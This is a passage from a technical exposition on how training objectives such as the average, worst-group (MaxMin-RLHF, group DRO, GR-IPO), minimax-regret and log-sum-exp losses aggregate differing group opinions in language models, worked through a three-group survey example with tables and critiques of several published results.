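Because the forward-KL centre is a mixture, its probability for each answer lies between the lowest and highest group shares, so the model will never give a harmful answer more often than the most prejudiced group does. Other measures don't guarantee this. Van Erven and Harremoës give an example with three answers and two groups, one split evenly between the first and third answers and the other between the second and third. The forward-KL centre is (¼, ¼, ½). Minimising the largest ratio p(a)/q(a) instead gives (⅓, ⅓, ⅓), so the third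 answer gets a third of the probability although half of each group chose it.

For reverse KL, *All you need is log* (2026) derives a geometric mixture. For each answer, this mixture raises each group's share to the power of that group's weight and multiplies the results, then rescales the products to sum to one. In the neighbour example, this gives 25.8% "yes", still well above the population's rate. A single group can also veto an answer, because the mixture gives zero probability to any answer that a group with positive weight never chooses.

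Under total variation, more than one answer distribution can be optimal. Nakiboğlu cites a result by Csiszár that guarantees a single optimum, or centre, for divergences built from a strictly convex function, but total variation is not one of these. Suppose one group splits evenly between answers 1 and 2 and another between answers 3 and 4. Giving all four answers 25% each is optimal, but so is giving 50% each to answers 1 and 3, which omits answer 2, chosen by half of the first group, and answer 4, chosen by half of the second.

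### When the outlier is prejudiced, and when it is not

The worst-group optimum doesn't depend on group sizes. A group affects it by lying at the edge of the range of opinion, however few people belong to it. If C shrank to 1% of the population, with A at 55% and B at 44%, the population marginal would fall to about 10%, but the worst-group optimum would stay at 29.7%.

In the neighbour example, the group with the most extreme answers is the prejudiced one. A designer who adopts a worst-group objective to be fair to minorities would therefore produce a model that objects to a neighbour of another race more than twice as often as the population does (29.7% or 32.5%, against 14.5%). A harm limit could prevent this, but the model would then match C's answers less closely.

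The worst-group objective has the opposite effect when the outlier is the least prejudiced group. If the group sizes stay the same but 60% of A, 50% of B and 5% of C say yes, the population marginal is 50.5%. The extremes are still 5% and 60%, so the worst-group optimum is still 29.7% under forward KL and 32.5% under total variation. The model is now much less prejudiced than the population. The objective has no built-in tendency to raise or lower prejudice, since it pulls the output towards the middle of the range whichever group is at each end.

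### If the prompt names the group

This conflict can disappear when the model's output is conditioned on the group. A flexible enough model can then match every group, which brings both the average and the largest divergence to zero, so both objectives have the same optimum.

The average and worst-group objectives differ only when something, such as limited capacity, stops the model from matching every group. Suppose the model recognises group A but can't tell B from C. The average objective, weighted by group size, gives B and C a shared rate of 24%, while the worst-group objective gives them 36.4%. Limited data or an added constraint, such as a harm limit, can have a similar effect.

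Trained models fall between the two cases. They use the group's name, but much of what they learn is common to all groups, as the wrong-country test by Cao and colleagues suggested.

### A single reward model also averages the groups

Developers usually train assistants on people's preferences between replies, with a method called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare pairs of replies, and a reward model learns to score replies so that the scores predict their choices. Reinforcement learning then trains the language model to write replies that score highly, with a penalty for drifting too far from where it started. The usual link between scores and choices is the Bradley–Terry formula,

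P(reply 1 preferred to reply 2) = exp(r₁) / ( exp(r₁) + exp(r₂) ),

where r₁ and r₂ are the two scores.

Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *MaxMin-RLHF*, argue that fitting one reward model to everyone's comparisons averages the groups, although nobody has chosen that rule. Let p_u be the share of group u that prefers one reply to another, and η(u) the group's share of the comparisons. They prove that the training loss equals Σ η(u) KL(p_u‖p_φ) plus a constant, where p_φ is the reward model's prediction, so the best prediction is the mixture Σ η(u) p_u. This is the population-marginal result with pairs of replies in place of survey answers, though the weights are shares of the labelled data rather than of the population. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) concludes that a model trained on an unrepresentative pool of contractors does not optimise society's preferences.

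Even this average may be impossible to reproduce with one set of scores, because a mixture of Bradley–Terry preferences need not follow the Bradley–Terry formula. Suppose half the labellers prefer X to Y and Y to Z with odds of 9 to 1, and therefore X to Z with odds of 81 to 1, while the other half are indifferent. The pooled shares are 70% for X over Y, 70% for Y over Z and 74.4% for X over Z, but scores that fit the first two shares imply 84.5% for the third. Majorities can also form a Condorcet cycle, preferring X to Y, Y to Z and Z to X, which no set of scores can reproduce. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (2026) cites a proof that the probability of such a cycle approaches one as the pool of annotators grows.

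### The impossibility result

Chakraborty and colleagues go on to bound the harm to a particular group. They take some other group j and define ε as the total variation between u and j, minus the largest total variation between j and any group other than u. This is positive only if u is further from j than every other group is. The distance between the pooled reward parameters and the ones that fit group u is then at least

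ε(1 − η(u)) / 4D,

where D limits the size of the features from which the reward model computes its scores. The bound grows as the group becomes more distinctive or supplies less of the data.

We can easily check the step behind this bound by treating "yes" and "no" as the two replies. For C, with A as the comparison group, ε is 0.55 − 0.10 = 0.45, so the pooled preference must be at least 0.45 × 0.9 = 0.405 from C's in total variation. The true distance is 0.455. For A, the bound is 0.05 and the true distance is 0.095. For B, ε is negative whichever group is the comparison, so there is no bound.

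Their main theorem carries this over to the finished language model. The "alignment gap" is how much better group u would do, by its own reward function, with a model trained for it alone. The theorem states that

gap ≥ ( λ_ψ / 64β²L ) · ε(1 − η(u)) / D²,

where β is the strength of the drift penalty, λ_ψ is the smallest eigenvalue of the feature matrix, and L depends on the smallest probability that the model gives to any reply. The last step of the published proof squares the distance between reward parameters but forgets to square ε(1 − η(u)). The argument therefore supports only the square of that factor, 0.164 instead of 0.405 for C, though the gap remains positive.

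The theorem also assumes unlimited data, rewards that are linear in fixed features, and a minimum probability for every reply, which make its bound a poor guide to the size of the gap in a real system. The basic conclusion holds without these assumptions, since one distribution cannot equal two different ones. For the same reason, the impossibility extends beyond single reward models. Any single language model that doesn't know whom it serves, including the one Chakraborty and colleagues propose, must leave some group with a gap.

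### MaxMin-RLHF and its experiments

MaxMin-RLHF fits several reward models and trains the language model to maximise the lowest group reward. Because the data often lack group labels, the algorithm first infers the groups from people's choices. It assigns each person to the reward model that best predicts their comparisons, refits each model to the people assigned to it, and repeats. Then, at each step of reinforcement learning, it finds the group with the lowest expected reward and updates the language model to increase that reward.

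This objective has a weakness that the KL version lacks. The group it favours can depend on an arbitrary choice of zero point for each group's scores. The Bradley–Terry formula uses only differences between scores, so adding 10 to all of one group's scores changes none of its predicted choices but stops it from being the worst-off group.

The first experiment used GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, to write film reviews. A simulated majority, which supplied 80% of the comparisons, wanted positive reviews, and a minority wanted short ones. The model wrote positive but long reviews when trained with a single reward, and positive, short ones when trained with MaxMin-RLHF. The two preferences are compatible, so the experiment shows that pooling can neglect a minority needlessly, but it does not test what happens when satisfying one group means disappointing another.

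The larger experiment used Tulu2-7B, with GPT-4 simulating groups of users with opposite preferences. In one pair, the first group wanted replies that an elementary school student could follow, and the second wanted replies that only a PhD student in the field could follow. When both groups supplied the same amount of data, a single reward model correctly predicted 67% of the first group's choices and 70% of the second's. When one group supplied ten times as much data as the other, the model correctly predicted 72% of the majority's choices but only 42% of the minority's, below the 50% expected from random guessing.

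Chakraborty and colleagues then had GPT-4 compare the trained models' replies to 50 instructions with those of the original Tulu2-7B. The table gives the trained models' win rates in percent, judged by each group's preferences, with the majority group first.

| Tastes of the two groups | MaxMin-RLHF | Single reward, equal data | Single reward, 10 to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elementary / PhD level | 57.5 / 60.0 | 56.0 / 52.0 | 55.1 / 45.1 |
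| Concise / informative | 54.5 / 56.0 | 53.7 / 54.0 | 54.0 / 46.0 |
| Friendly / unfriendly | 57.8 / 55.6 | 55.9 / 52.6 | 56.0 / 45.0 |

The contrast with the 10-to-1 column is striking but not quite fair, because the reward models for MaxMin-RLHF were trained on data from evenly divided users. Compared with a single reward model trained on equal data, MaxMin-RLHF improves the worse-served group's results by 5.5, 0.8 and 2.9 points, which are small gains for a test with 50 instructions. Both groups of users, despite their opposite tastes, also preferred the MaxMin-RLHF model to the original more than half the time, so part of the gain presumably comes from better writing in general.

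*SharedRep-RLHF* (2025) found that MaxMin-RLHF performs significantly worse when some groups supply much less data than others, because it has to estimate a separate reward for each group. To address this, SharedRep-RLHF learns traits that the groups share and uses them to improve the reward estimate for each group.

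## How worst-group training works

MaxMin-RLHF finds the group with the lowest reward at every step and trains only for that group. In *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019) use group distributionally robust optimisation (group DRO). Group DRO keeps a weight for every group and gradually shifts weight towards the groups with high loss. An earlier algorithm, which reselected the worst groups at each step, was unstable in some of their tests.

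### A game between the model and the group weights

Let L_g(θ) be the loss of group g when the model has parameters θ, and let λ_g be the group weights. As in the proof of the redundancy-capacity theorem, the largest loss is also the largest weighted average of the losses, so

min_θ max_g L_g(θ) = min_θ max_λ Σ_g λ_g L_g(θ).

The right-hand side describes a game in which training adjusts θ to lower the weighted loss and an opponent adjusts λ to raise it. Each λ represents a mix of groups that the model might be used with after training, and "distributionally robust" means that the model is trained for the worst such mix.

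Ramesh, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Group Robust Preference Optimization in Reward-free RLHF*, apply this game to preference training. Their method, group robust preference optimisation, adds the group's name to the prompt and needs no reward model. One variant, GR-DPO, uses the loss of direct preference optimisation (DPO). For a prompt with a preferred and a rejected answer, that loss is −ln σ(βh), where σ is the logistic function, β sets how strongly training holds the model to its starting point, and h is how much training has raised the preferred answer's log-probability relative to the rejected answer's. The other variant, GR-IPO, uses the squared loss (h − 1/(2β))² of identity preference optimisation (IPO).

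The algorithm starts with a weight for each group and two step sizes, η_λ for the weights and η_θ for the model. N is the number of training examples, and N_g is the number from group g. The algorithm then repeats four steps.

1. Draw a group at random with probability N_g/N, then draw one example from that group.
2. Compute the model's loss ℓ on the example, and multiply the group's weight by exp(η_λ · ℓ · N/N_g). The other weights stay as they are.
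3. Divide all the weights by their sum, so that they add to one again.
4. Change the parameters by −η_θ · λ_g · (N/N_g) · ∇ℓ, which is an ordinary gradient step scaled by the group's new weight. If this takes θ outside the permitted range, move it back to the nearest permitted point.

The factor N/N_g corrects for larger groups being drawn more often. A group with a tenth of the data is drawn a tenth of the time, but each of its examples counts ten times, so on average group size has no effect. Because step 2 multiplies the weights, a group's weight after many steps is proportional to the exponential of the sum of its scaled losses. The weights therefore reflect losses from all of training, not just the most recent ones.

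The main text of the paper gives the DPO loss in the algorithm as ln σ(βh), which has the wrong sign. Because this value is negative, implementing the algorithm as printed would reduce the weights of badly served groups. The convergence proof uses the correct loss, −ln σ(βh).

### Three steps by hand

The neighbour example with a shared output illustrates the game. The model has a single parameter, the log-odds of "yes", and starts at the population marginal of 14.5%. The weights start at one third each, with η_λ = 0.1 and η_θ = 0.5. To shorten the arithmetic, each draw uses the group's full answer shares instead of one person's answer, so the loss is the forward KL, with slope q − p_g. Suppose the first three draws are A, C and B.

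| Step | Group drawn | Forward KL | KL × N/N_g | Weights of A, B, C afterwards | Model's "yes" afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | | | | 33.3%, 33.3%, 33.3% | 14.5% |
| 1 | A | 0.047 | 0.09 | 33.5%, 33.2%, 33.2% | 14.1% |
| 2 | C | 0.563 | 5.63 | 26.8%, 26.6%, 46.6% | 32.4% |
| 3 | B | 0.079 | 0.20 | 26.7%, 26.9%, 46.4% | 31.1% |

Most of the change happens when the algorithm draws C. C's divergence is 0.563, and dividing by C's share of the data, one tenth, gives a scaled loss of 5.63. The algorithm multiplies C's weight by exp(0.563), or 1.76, and renormalises it to 46.6%. The scaled slope is then 10 × 0.466 × (0.141 − 0.6) = −2.14. The algorithm subtracts half of this slope from the log-odds, which raises them from −1.81 to −0.74 and the probability of "yes" from 14.1% to 32.4%.

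The output of 32.4% overshoots the worst-group optimum of 29.7%. At this output, A's divergence is 0.23 and C's is 0.16, so A's weight tends to grow faster than C's and the output moves back down. With much smaller step sizes and many more steps, the average output settles near 29.7%. The average weights approach 55% for A, 45% for C and zero for B, which are the weights in the redundancy-capacity theorem. B's weight approaches zero because its divergence at 29.7% is only 0.06, so the other two groups accumulate loss faster.

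### When the method converges

Ramesh and colleagues prove that the expected gap between the worst-group loss and its lowest possible value shrinks in proportion to 1/√T, where T is the number of steps. Halving the gap therefore takes four times as many steps. The proof requires the loss to be non-negative, bounded, convex in the parameters and limited in slope, and the parameters to stay within a bounded convex set.

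The DPO loss meets these conditions for a *log-linear policy*, a model in which the probability of answer y to prompt x is proportional to exp(θ·φ(x, y)), where the features φ are fixed and training changes only θ. A language model has this form when only its last layer is trained. In this setting, Ramesh and colleagues also prove that the game has an equilibrium, a pair of model and group weights where changing the model alone cannot lower the weighted loss and changing the weights alone cannot raise it.

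The bound grows with √(N/N_min), where N is the total number of examples and N_min is the number in the smallest group, because small groups are drawn rarely and their updates are multiplied by large factors, which makes training noisy. Drawing every group equally often replaces N/N_min with the number of groups, which is never larger. Ramesh and colleagues still drew groups in proportion to their size, which they found the most numerically stable.

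The guarantee applies to the parameters averaged over all steps, but the algorithm returns the parameters from the last step. In the example, the guarantee covers the average output rather than the output when training stops.

### What changes in a full network

When training changes every layer, the loss is no longer convex and the proof doesn't apply. A convex problem always has some fixed set of weights that leads to the worst-group optimum, but a non-convex one may not. Sagawa and colleagues give an example with two data points in which the best worst-case loss is 0.6, but training with any fixed pair of weights ends at 1.0. Ordinary weighted training with the game's final weights may therefore not give the same result as the game.

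Memorisation is a more practical problem. A large network can fit every training example in every group, and once all the training losses are near zero, changing the group weights has almost no effect. Sagawa and colleagues tested group DRO on two image tasks and on MultiNLI, a test of whether one sentence follows from another. Each group combined a correct label with a misleading cue, such as a waterbird photographed against land. In Waterbirds, one of the image tasks, the smallest group had only 56 of the 4,795 training images.

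| Worst-group test accuracy, in percent | Average loss, full training | Group DRO, full training | Average loss, stopped early | Group DRO, stopped early |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds (birds) | 60.0 | 76.9 | 6.7 | 86.0 |
| CelebA (hair colour) | 41.1 | 41.1 | 25.0 | 88.3 |
| MultiNLI (sentence pairs) | 65.7 | 66.4 | 66.0 | 77.7 |

With full training, group DRO did not change worst-group accuracy on CelebA and hardly changed it on MultiNLI. The networks classified at least 99% of the worst group's training examples correctly but generalised poorly to new ones. Stopping early prevented the networks from memorising all the training examples, and group DRO then raised worst-group accuracy by 12 to 79 percentage points compared with training on the average loss. Average accuracy fell by up to 3 points.

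Sagawa and colleagues also tried a much simpler method, giving every group the same weight throughout training. After tuning, this came within 6 points of group DRO's worst-group accuracy on both image tasks, so it is the baseline that a worst-group method has to beat. On MultiNLI, its worst-group accuracy was only 64.8%, compared with 66.4% for training on the average loss and 77.7% for group DRO, because the network overemphasised a rare group at the expense of others.

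For survey answers, the risk from memorisation depends on whether the prompt names the group. If it does, a large model can memorise each group's answer shares on the training questions and still be wrong about some groups on new questions. If it doesn't, the model gives every group the same output, so memorising cannot remove the disagreement between groups A and C, and the group weights matter throughout training.

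### The test on five countries

Ramesh and colleagues tried GR-IPO on GlobalOpinionQA with Gemma-2B, a small open model from Google. They used answers from Nigeria (572 questions), Egypt (570), India (376), China (309) and Japan (712). The prompt gave the country and the question with lettered options, and the target was a single letter. They first trained the model to give each country's most popular answer. Then they trained it on pairs of answers, with the most popular one marked as preferred and another option, chosen at random, marked as rejected. They repeated the experiment with five random seeds and kept a tenth of the data for testing.

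GR-IPO had a lower worst-group loss than ordinary IPO and ranked a larger share of the test pairs correctly for the worst-served country. The losses of the five countries also moved closer together. The algorithm raised the weights of groups 2 and 5, on which the model was least accurate before the pairwise training began. If the group numbers follow the order in which the paper lists the countries, these are Egypt and Japan. Japan had the most data, so the weights would reflect difficulty rather than a shortage of examples.

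The result is encouraging but limited. Ramesh and colleagues show it only in charts, and a tenth of the data is only about 31 questions for China and 71 for Japan. They compared GR-IPO with ordinary IPO but not with fixed equal weights. Their simulations, which had two artificial groups and 300 preference pairs, did include a version that weights each group inversely to its size. Both robust variants usually had a lower worst-group loss than these fixed weights, especially when one group was harder to learn. But in some of the simulations GR-IPO overfitted and chose worse actions than ordinary IPO. Ramesh and colleagues say their method has no significant advantage when groups are equal in size and difficulty.

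### Ranking the top answer is not matching the distribution

Ramesh and colleagues describe their goal as aligning the model with each country's answer shares. The training pairs discard almost all of that information, because the most popular answer is always the preferred one, whether 95% or 35% of the country chose it.

The loss makes this worse. With β set to 0.01, (h − 1/(2β))² is smallest at h = 50, where training has multiplied the odds of the top answer against each alternative by e⁵⁰. A model that reached this target would put almost all its probability on one option. In the neighbour example, it would answer "no" for A and B and "yes" for C with near certainty. Its outputs for A and B would be indistinguishable, although B's members say yes three times as often as A's. Its output for C would be 40 percentage points from the group's real answers, hardly better than the population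 marginal, which is 45.5 points away.

The experiment therefore tests robust *ranking*, meaning whether the model puts each country's top answer above another option, even for the country where it performs worst. It doesn't show that worst-group training brings a model closer to every country's distribution of answers.

The simplest way to train for distributions is to keep the four steps unchanged but replace the pairwise loss with the forward KL from the group's shares, the loss used by Suh and colleagues. The hand calculation above made this change. Another option is to keep the pairs but let the winner vary, so that "yes" beats "no" in 60% of C's pairs. The DPO loss is then smallest where βh = ln(0.6/0.4). With β = 1 and a starting model that gives both answers equal probability, the trained model gives "yes" a probability of exactly 60%.

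The squared IPO loss can't match the correct log-odds for all the groups with a single β. When the winners vary, its optimum is h = 0.1/β for C and −0.45/β for A, while the correct log-odds are 0.41 and −2.94. Matching them requires a β of about 0.25 for C and about 0.15 for A.

Jian and Yang (2026), in *TPO*, limit the winner's lead in another way. They protect DPO against three kinds of change after training: a different mix of groups, differently worded prompts, and different preferences within a group. They handle the first by reweighting groups, as Ramesh and colleagues do, and the second by training on slightly disturbed versions of each prompt's numerical representation. For the third, they assume that up to a fraction ρ of the preference labels could be reversed, so the best value of βh is ln((1 − ρ)/ρ) instead of infinity. With ρ = 0.4, this is ln(0.6/0.4), which happens to be the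 right target for group C on the neighbour question. But a group has the same ρ for every question, while the size of its minority varies by question, so the method makes the model less certain without matching the shares.

Jian and Yang measured how often models ranked pairs of replies correctly after the mix of groups had changed. With Qwen2.5-0.5B, worst-group accuracy was 76.2% for ordinary DPO, 76.8% with group reweighting alone and 81.7% with all three protections. With Llama-3.2-1B, group reweighting alone made almost no difference. The groups were six clusters of similar texts found by an algorithm, so the results are only weak evidence about demographic groups.

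### The entropy floor

Once the winners vary, or once the model trains on individual people's answers, a group's own disagreement becomes part of its loss. For group g, the cross-entropy loss on individual answers equals

H(p_g) + KL(p_g‖q),

where H(p_g) is the entropy of the group's answers. No model can get below H(p_g), because it cannot know which member of the group is answering. This entropy floor is 0.20 nats for A, 0.42 for B and 0.67 for C.

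The floors don't affect ordinary training, because they only add a constant to the average loss. But they differ between groups, so they change which group has the largest loss. Suppose the prompt names the group and the model already matches all three perfectly. C still has the highest cross-entropy, so its weight keeps growing. With equal starting weights and η_λ = 0.1, C holds about 92% of the weight after 100 steps in an average run. Training then focuses almost entirely on C, whose loss can't fall any further, and would be slow to correct a new error on A.

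When all groups share one output, the floors change the optimum itself. If the model assigns "yes" a probability below 50%, "yes" has the higher loss, and group C has the highest cross-entropy because its members answer "yes" most often. Above 50%, "no" has the higher loss and group A has the highest cross-entropy. The worst-group cross-entropy is therefore smallest at 50%, where both answers have a loss of ln 2, or 0.69 nats.

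| | "Yes" 29.7%: cross-entropy | "Yes" 29.7%: forward KL | "Yes" 50%: cross-entropy | "Yes" 50%: forward KL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.69 | 0.49 |
| Group B | 0.48 | 0.06 | 0.69 | 0.27 |
| Group C | 0.87 | 0.20 | 0.69 | 0.02 |

A designer who used cross-entropy without noticing this would get a model that objects to a neighbour of another race 50% of the time, compared with 29.7% under forward KL and 14.5% in the population. The figure is 50% because, in general, worst-group cross-entropy is smallest at the highest-entropy mixture of the groups, which is the most evenly divided mixture that the weights can produce. If 40% of C said yes instead of 60%, that mixture would be C's own distribution, and A and B would have no influence on the output.

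### Subtracting the floor

Oren, Sagawa and colleagues met the same problem in *Distributionally Robust Language Modeling* (2019), when they trained language models on a mixture of news and restaurant reviews. News is harder to predict, so worst-case training on the raw loss concentrated almost entirely on news, even where the model could not improve. They subtracted an estimate of each topic's entropy from its loss, which made the objective the largest KL divergence across topics. With a training mixture of 10% reviews, the corrected method lowered perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, by 5.5 points on reviews compared with ordinary training. Without the subtraction, the model again did poorly on reviews.

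Agarwal and Zhang (2022), in *Minimax Regret Optimization for Robust Machine Learning under Distribution Shift*, state the idea for any loss. They define a group's *regret*, or excess loss, as its loss minus the lowest loss any available model can achieve for that group, and they minimise the largest regret. One of their examples has two data sources. The first always gives 0.1, and the second gives 0 or 1 with equal probability, so its mean is 0.5. The learner must choose one prediction for both sources, either 0.3 or 0.6, and its loss is the squared error.

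| Squared error | Estimate 0.3 | Estimate 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Constant source | 0.04 | 0.25 |
| Random source | 0.29 | 0.26 |
| Largest error | 0.29 | 0.26 |
| Largest regret | 0.03 | 0.21 |

Minimising the largest error gives 0.6, because the random source has a high error whatever the learner does. Minimising the largest regret instead gives 0.3, which is much closer to the constant source and raises the random source's error by only 0.03. *Efficient Stochastic Approximation of Minimax Excess Risk Optimization* (2023) notes that group DRO is especially prone to this problem, because its groups can differ greatly in noise.

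Survey data make the correction easy because the answer shares give each group's entropy directly, apart from sampling noise in small groups. Using forward KL as the loss subtracts this entropy automatically. A group's excess divergence is likewise its divergence minus the lowest value that any permitted output could reach for that group. If every output is permitted, the lowest value is zero, so the excess divergence equals the divergence. Under a harm limit, the lowest value may be above zero, because the model may be unable to match group C even when that is its only objective.

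With ordinary text, nobody knows the lowest achievable loss, so a common substitute is the loss of another model. *DoReMi* (Xie, Pham and colleagues, 2023) first trains a small reference model, then trains a second small model with group DRO, using the amount by which its loss exceeds the reference model's. The resulting weights determine the mix of training text for a much larger model. On The Pile, a dataset with 22 kinds of text, this raised the large model's average accuracy on five question-answering and word-prediction tests by 6.5 percentage points. It also improved prediction for every kind of text, including those whose share of the mix had fallen.

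Such a reference would be risky for opinions. Suppose the reference model predicts the population marginal of 14.5% "yes" for every group. A new model with the same output has zero excess loss for all three groups, although its divergence from C is 0.55. Any increase in "yes" raises A's loss above the reference, and any decrease raises C's, so the population marginal is the worst-group optimum and training returns the output it was meant to correct. The substitute works only if the reference model fits each group about as well as possible, for instance because each group has its own separately trained reference.

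Subtracting the floor can also lead to a worse choice. Agarwal and Zhang describe two groups and three models:

| Loss | Model 1 | Model 2 | Model 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group 1 | 0 | 0.5 | slightly above 0.5 |
| Group 2 | 1 | 0.9 | 0.4 |

The regrets of model 2 are 0.5 and 0.5, and those of model 3 are slightly above 0.5 and zero. Minimax regret therefore selects model 2, which leaves the second group with a loss of 0.9 to spare the first group a tiny increase. The raw worst-case loss selects model 3, which Agarwal and Zhang call arguably the right choice. The first group's regrets are large only because model 1 suits it perfectly, at the other group's expense. Regret compares a group's loss with the loss it could have had, so it gives more weight to a group that has an excellent alternative, even if that alternative doesn't suit the other group. Raw loss ignores alternatives, which is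 reasonable when a high loss is a real hardship and not just disagreement within the group.

### Closeness that comes from entropy alone

Entropy can also make a group look better served than it is. Dominguez-Olmedo, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023), in *Questioning the Survey Responses of Large Language Models*, put 25 questions from the American Community Survey, a large census survey, to 43 models ranging from GPT-2 to GPT-4 and read the answers from option-token probabilities. Many models favoured whichever option was labelled A. When the researchers averaged over different orders of the options, the base models' answers became almost uniform, whatever the question. Instruction-tuned models' answers varied more but were still closer to uniform than to the census. Even GPT-4, the model nearest to the human answers, was closer to the census than to an equal split on only 6 of the 25 questions.

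A model that answers almost at random is closest to the groups whose answers are most evenly spread. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues found this pattern across the US states and in the surveys behind OpinionQA and GlobalOpinionQA. The pattern offers a simpler explanation for some earlier results from Santurkar and colleagues, who found that models represented people over 65 and widowed people poorly. Those two groups gave the answers furthest from uniform among the age and marital-status groups.

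In the neighbour example, a model that guesses "yes" half the time has a forward KL of 0.49 from A, 0.27 from B and only 0.02 from C. It therefore appears to share the views of C, the prejudiced group, even though it is only guessing. This bias is the opposite of cross-entropy's, which made C look badly served by a perfect model, and subtracting the floor doesn't remove it. If worst-group training on forward KL starts from such a model, it will first put weight on the most unanimous groups. This is sensible because the model's errors are largest there, but the early weights are not evidence that the model had neglected those groups' opinions in particular. To test for such neglect, researchers need to compare each group's score with the score that an equal-probability guess gets for the same group.

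## Objectives between the average and the worst group

In the neighbour example, group B has no influence on the shared output under the worst-group objective. B is 40% of the population, so a designer may well want its answers to affect that output.

Minimizing the maximum divergence also leaves the outputs for other groups undetermined once the worst-served group can't improve. Suppose the prompt names the group, but C's divergence can't fall below 0.2 nats. Any output for A with a divergence of up to 0.2 then scores equally well, so the model's rate of "yes" for A could be anywhere from 0.03% to 30%. The model could match A's actual rate of 5% without matching any other group less closely, but the objective doesn't reward this.

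### Mixing the average with the maximum

The simplest remedy is a weighted sum, which Ramesh and colleagues propose as an extension of their method:

(1 − χ) Σ_g μ_g L_g + χ max_g L_g.

Here L_g is group g's loss, the μ_g are fixed weights, and χ runs from 0 (the average) to 1 (the maximum). In the game between the model and an opponent that chooses the group weights, the opponent controls only a fraction χ of the total weight, so each group g keeps a weight of at least (1 − χ)μ_g.

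For A, B and C, with forward KL as the loss and the population shares as μ, the best shared output is (1 − χ) × 14.5% + χ × 60% as long as C is the worst-served group. For example, χ = 0.2 gives 23.6% "yes". At χ ≈ ⅓ the output reaches 29.7%, where A's divergence equals C's, and it stays there for every larger χ. Choosing χ = 0.5 as a compromise would therefore give the same output as the pure worst-group objective.

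*Minimax Group Fairness* (Diana, Gill and colleagues, 2020) instead minimises the average loss while keeping every group's loss at or below a cap γ. In the example, a cap of 0.25 nats gives 26.3% "yes", and no shared output can meet a cap below 0.197. The cap is easier to interpret than χ because it has the same units as the loss. The method also resolves the problem of A's undetermined output, because it selects the model with the lowest average loss among those that meet the cap.

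### The log-sum-exp family

Park, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *RLHF from Heterogeneous Feedback via Personalization and Preference Aggregation*, combine the rewards r₁ to r_N of N people with the formula

Agg_α(r) = (1/α) ln( (1/N) Σ_i exp(α r_i) ),

and use the plain mean when α = 0. As α falls towards minus infinity, the result approaches the lowest reward, and as α rises towards infinity, it approaches the highest. Park and colleagues choose this family because it satisfies six axioms from social choice theory. For example, raising one person's reward never lowers the total, and adding the same constant to everyone's reward doesn't change which option is best. Another axiom, the Pigou–Dalton principle, favours transfers from better-off to worse-off people. This one holds only when α is zero or negative. With α = 1, rewards of 0 and 2 combine to 1.43, but rewards of 1 and 1 combine to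 only 1.

For losses, the sign is reversed. *On Tilted Losses in Machine Learning* (Li, Beirami and colleagues, 2021) studies (1/t) ln( average of exp(tL) ), which runs from the average loss at t = 0 to the maximum loss as t grows. Its gradient is a weighted average of the separate gradients, with weights proportional to exp(tL), so a group g with population share w_g gets weight proportional to w_g exp(tL_g). This is again a game against an opponent who chooses the weights, but the opponent's objective now subtracts 1/t times the KL divergence of those weights from the population shares. For small t, the tilted loss is roughly the average loss plus t/2 times the variance of the losses.

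The best shared output under forward KL is the mixture of the group distributions with these weights. At t = 5, the weights are 49% for A, 24% for B and 27% for C, and the model answers yes 22.5% of the time.

| Objective | "Yes" | KL from A | KL from B | KL from C | Average weighted by size |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average | 14.5% | 0.047 | 0.000 | 0.548 | 0.078 |
| Log-sum-exp, t = 5 | 22.5% | 0.118 | 0.018 | 0.325 | 0.098 |
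| Weighted sum, χ = 0.2 | 23.6% | 0.129 | 0.023 | 0.301 | 0.104 |
| Average, every group capped at 0.25 | 26.3% | 0.158 | 0.037 | 0.250 | 0.119 |
| Log-sum-exp, t = 20 | 27.3% | 0.170 | 0.043 | 0.233 | 0.125 |
| Maximum, or weighted sum with χ above ⅓ | 29.7% | 0.197 | 0.059 | 0.197 | 0.142 |

With a yes/no question and a shared output, all these objectives give an output between 14.5% and 29.7%. They differ in how easily a designer can predict that output. The right t depends on the size of the losses, and a t that has a strong effect on losses of several nats has a weak effect on divergences as small as these. Li and colleagues show that the curvature of the objective can grow in proportion to t, so training close to the maximum needs smaller steps.

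The result also depends on whether the formula combines scores for a whole distribution, as above, or rewards for single answers, as Park and colleagues do. If rewards correspond to log-probabilities, their minimum rule takes the lowest share that any group gives to each answer and rescales these shares to total 100%. For A, B and C the lowest shares are 5% for "yes" and 40% for "no", so the model answers "yes" 11.1% of the time. This rule holds down any answer that some group rarely gives, and here it puts "yes" below the population marginal. Taking the minimum over whole distributions instead brings the output closer to the group it fits worst, and gives 29.7% for "yes".

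Park and colleagues warn that participants can manipulate the minimum rule for single answers. In their example, one person assigns 60% to an answer and everyone else assigns it 20%. If everyone reports honestly, the pooled figure is 33%, but if the first person claims 87%, it is exactly 60%. They propose charging participants for the effect of their reports on everyone else.

### Penalising the spread between groups

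Another approach adds a penalty for unequal losses, such as

average loss + β × variance of the group losses.

*Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation (REx)* (2020) uses a penalty of this kind for a different purpose, to help a model trained on several data sources perform well on new ones. The paper also describes a min-max version in which the opponent may give groups negative weights. All groups but the worst get negative weight, so raising their losses lowers the training objective. In the limit of ever more negative weights, this forces all the losses to be equal.

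The variance penalty can have the same effect. In the earlier case, C is stuck at 0.2 nats and the model can match A and B exactly. With β = 15 and equal group weights, the objective is lowest when A and B each have a divergence of 0.1 nats. Training would therefore make the model worse for A and B without improving it for C.

Martinez, Bertran and Sapiro (2020) call this unnecessary harm in *Minimax Pareto Fairness*. They prove that a model with equal losses can never beat their worst-group solution for any group, and warn that narrowing the gap can raise the largest loss when there are more than two groups. Similarly, when A, B and C share one output, the variance of their divergences is smallest at about 31.7% "yes", where A's divergence is 0.22, above the 0.197 that minimizing the maximum alone achieves. Log-sum-exp avoids the problem because its weights are always positive, so a higher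 loss for any group makes the objective worse.

### Improving the next-worst group

Martinez and colleagues select the model with the lowest worst-group loss among those that are Pareto optimal. A model is Pareto optimal if no other available model is at least as good for every group and better for at least one. This rules out a model that fits group A poorly when group C's loss cannot be reduced further, since matching A exactly harms no other group.

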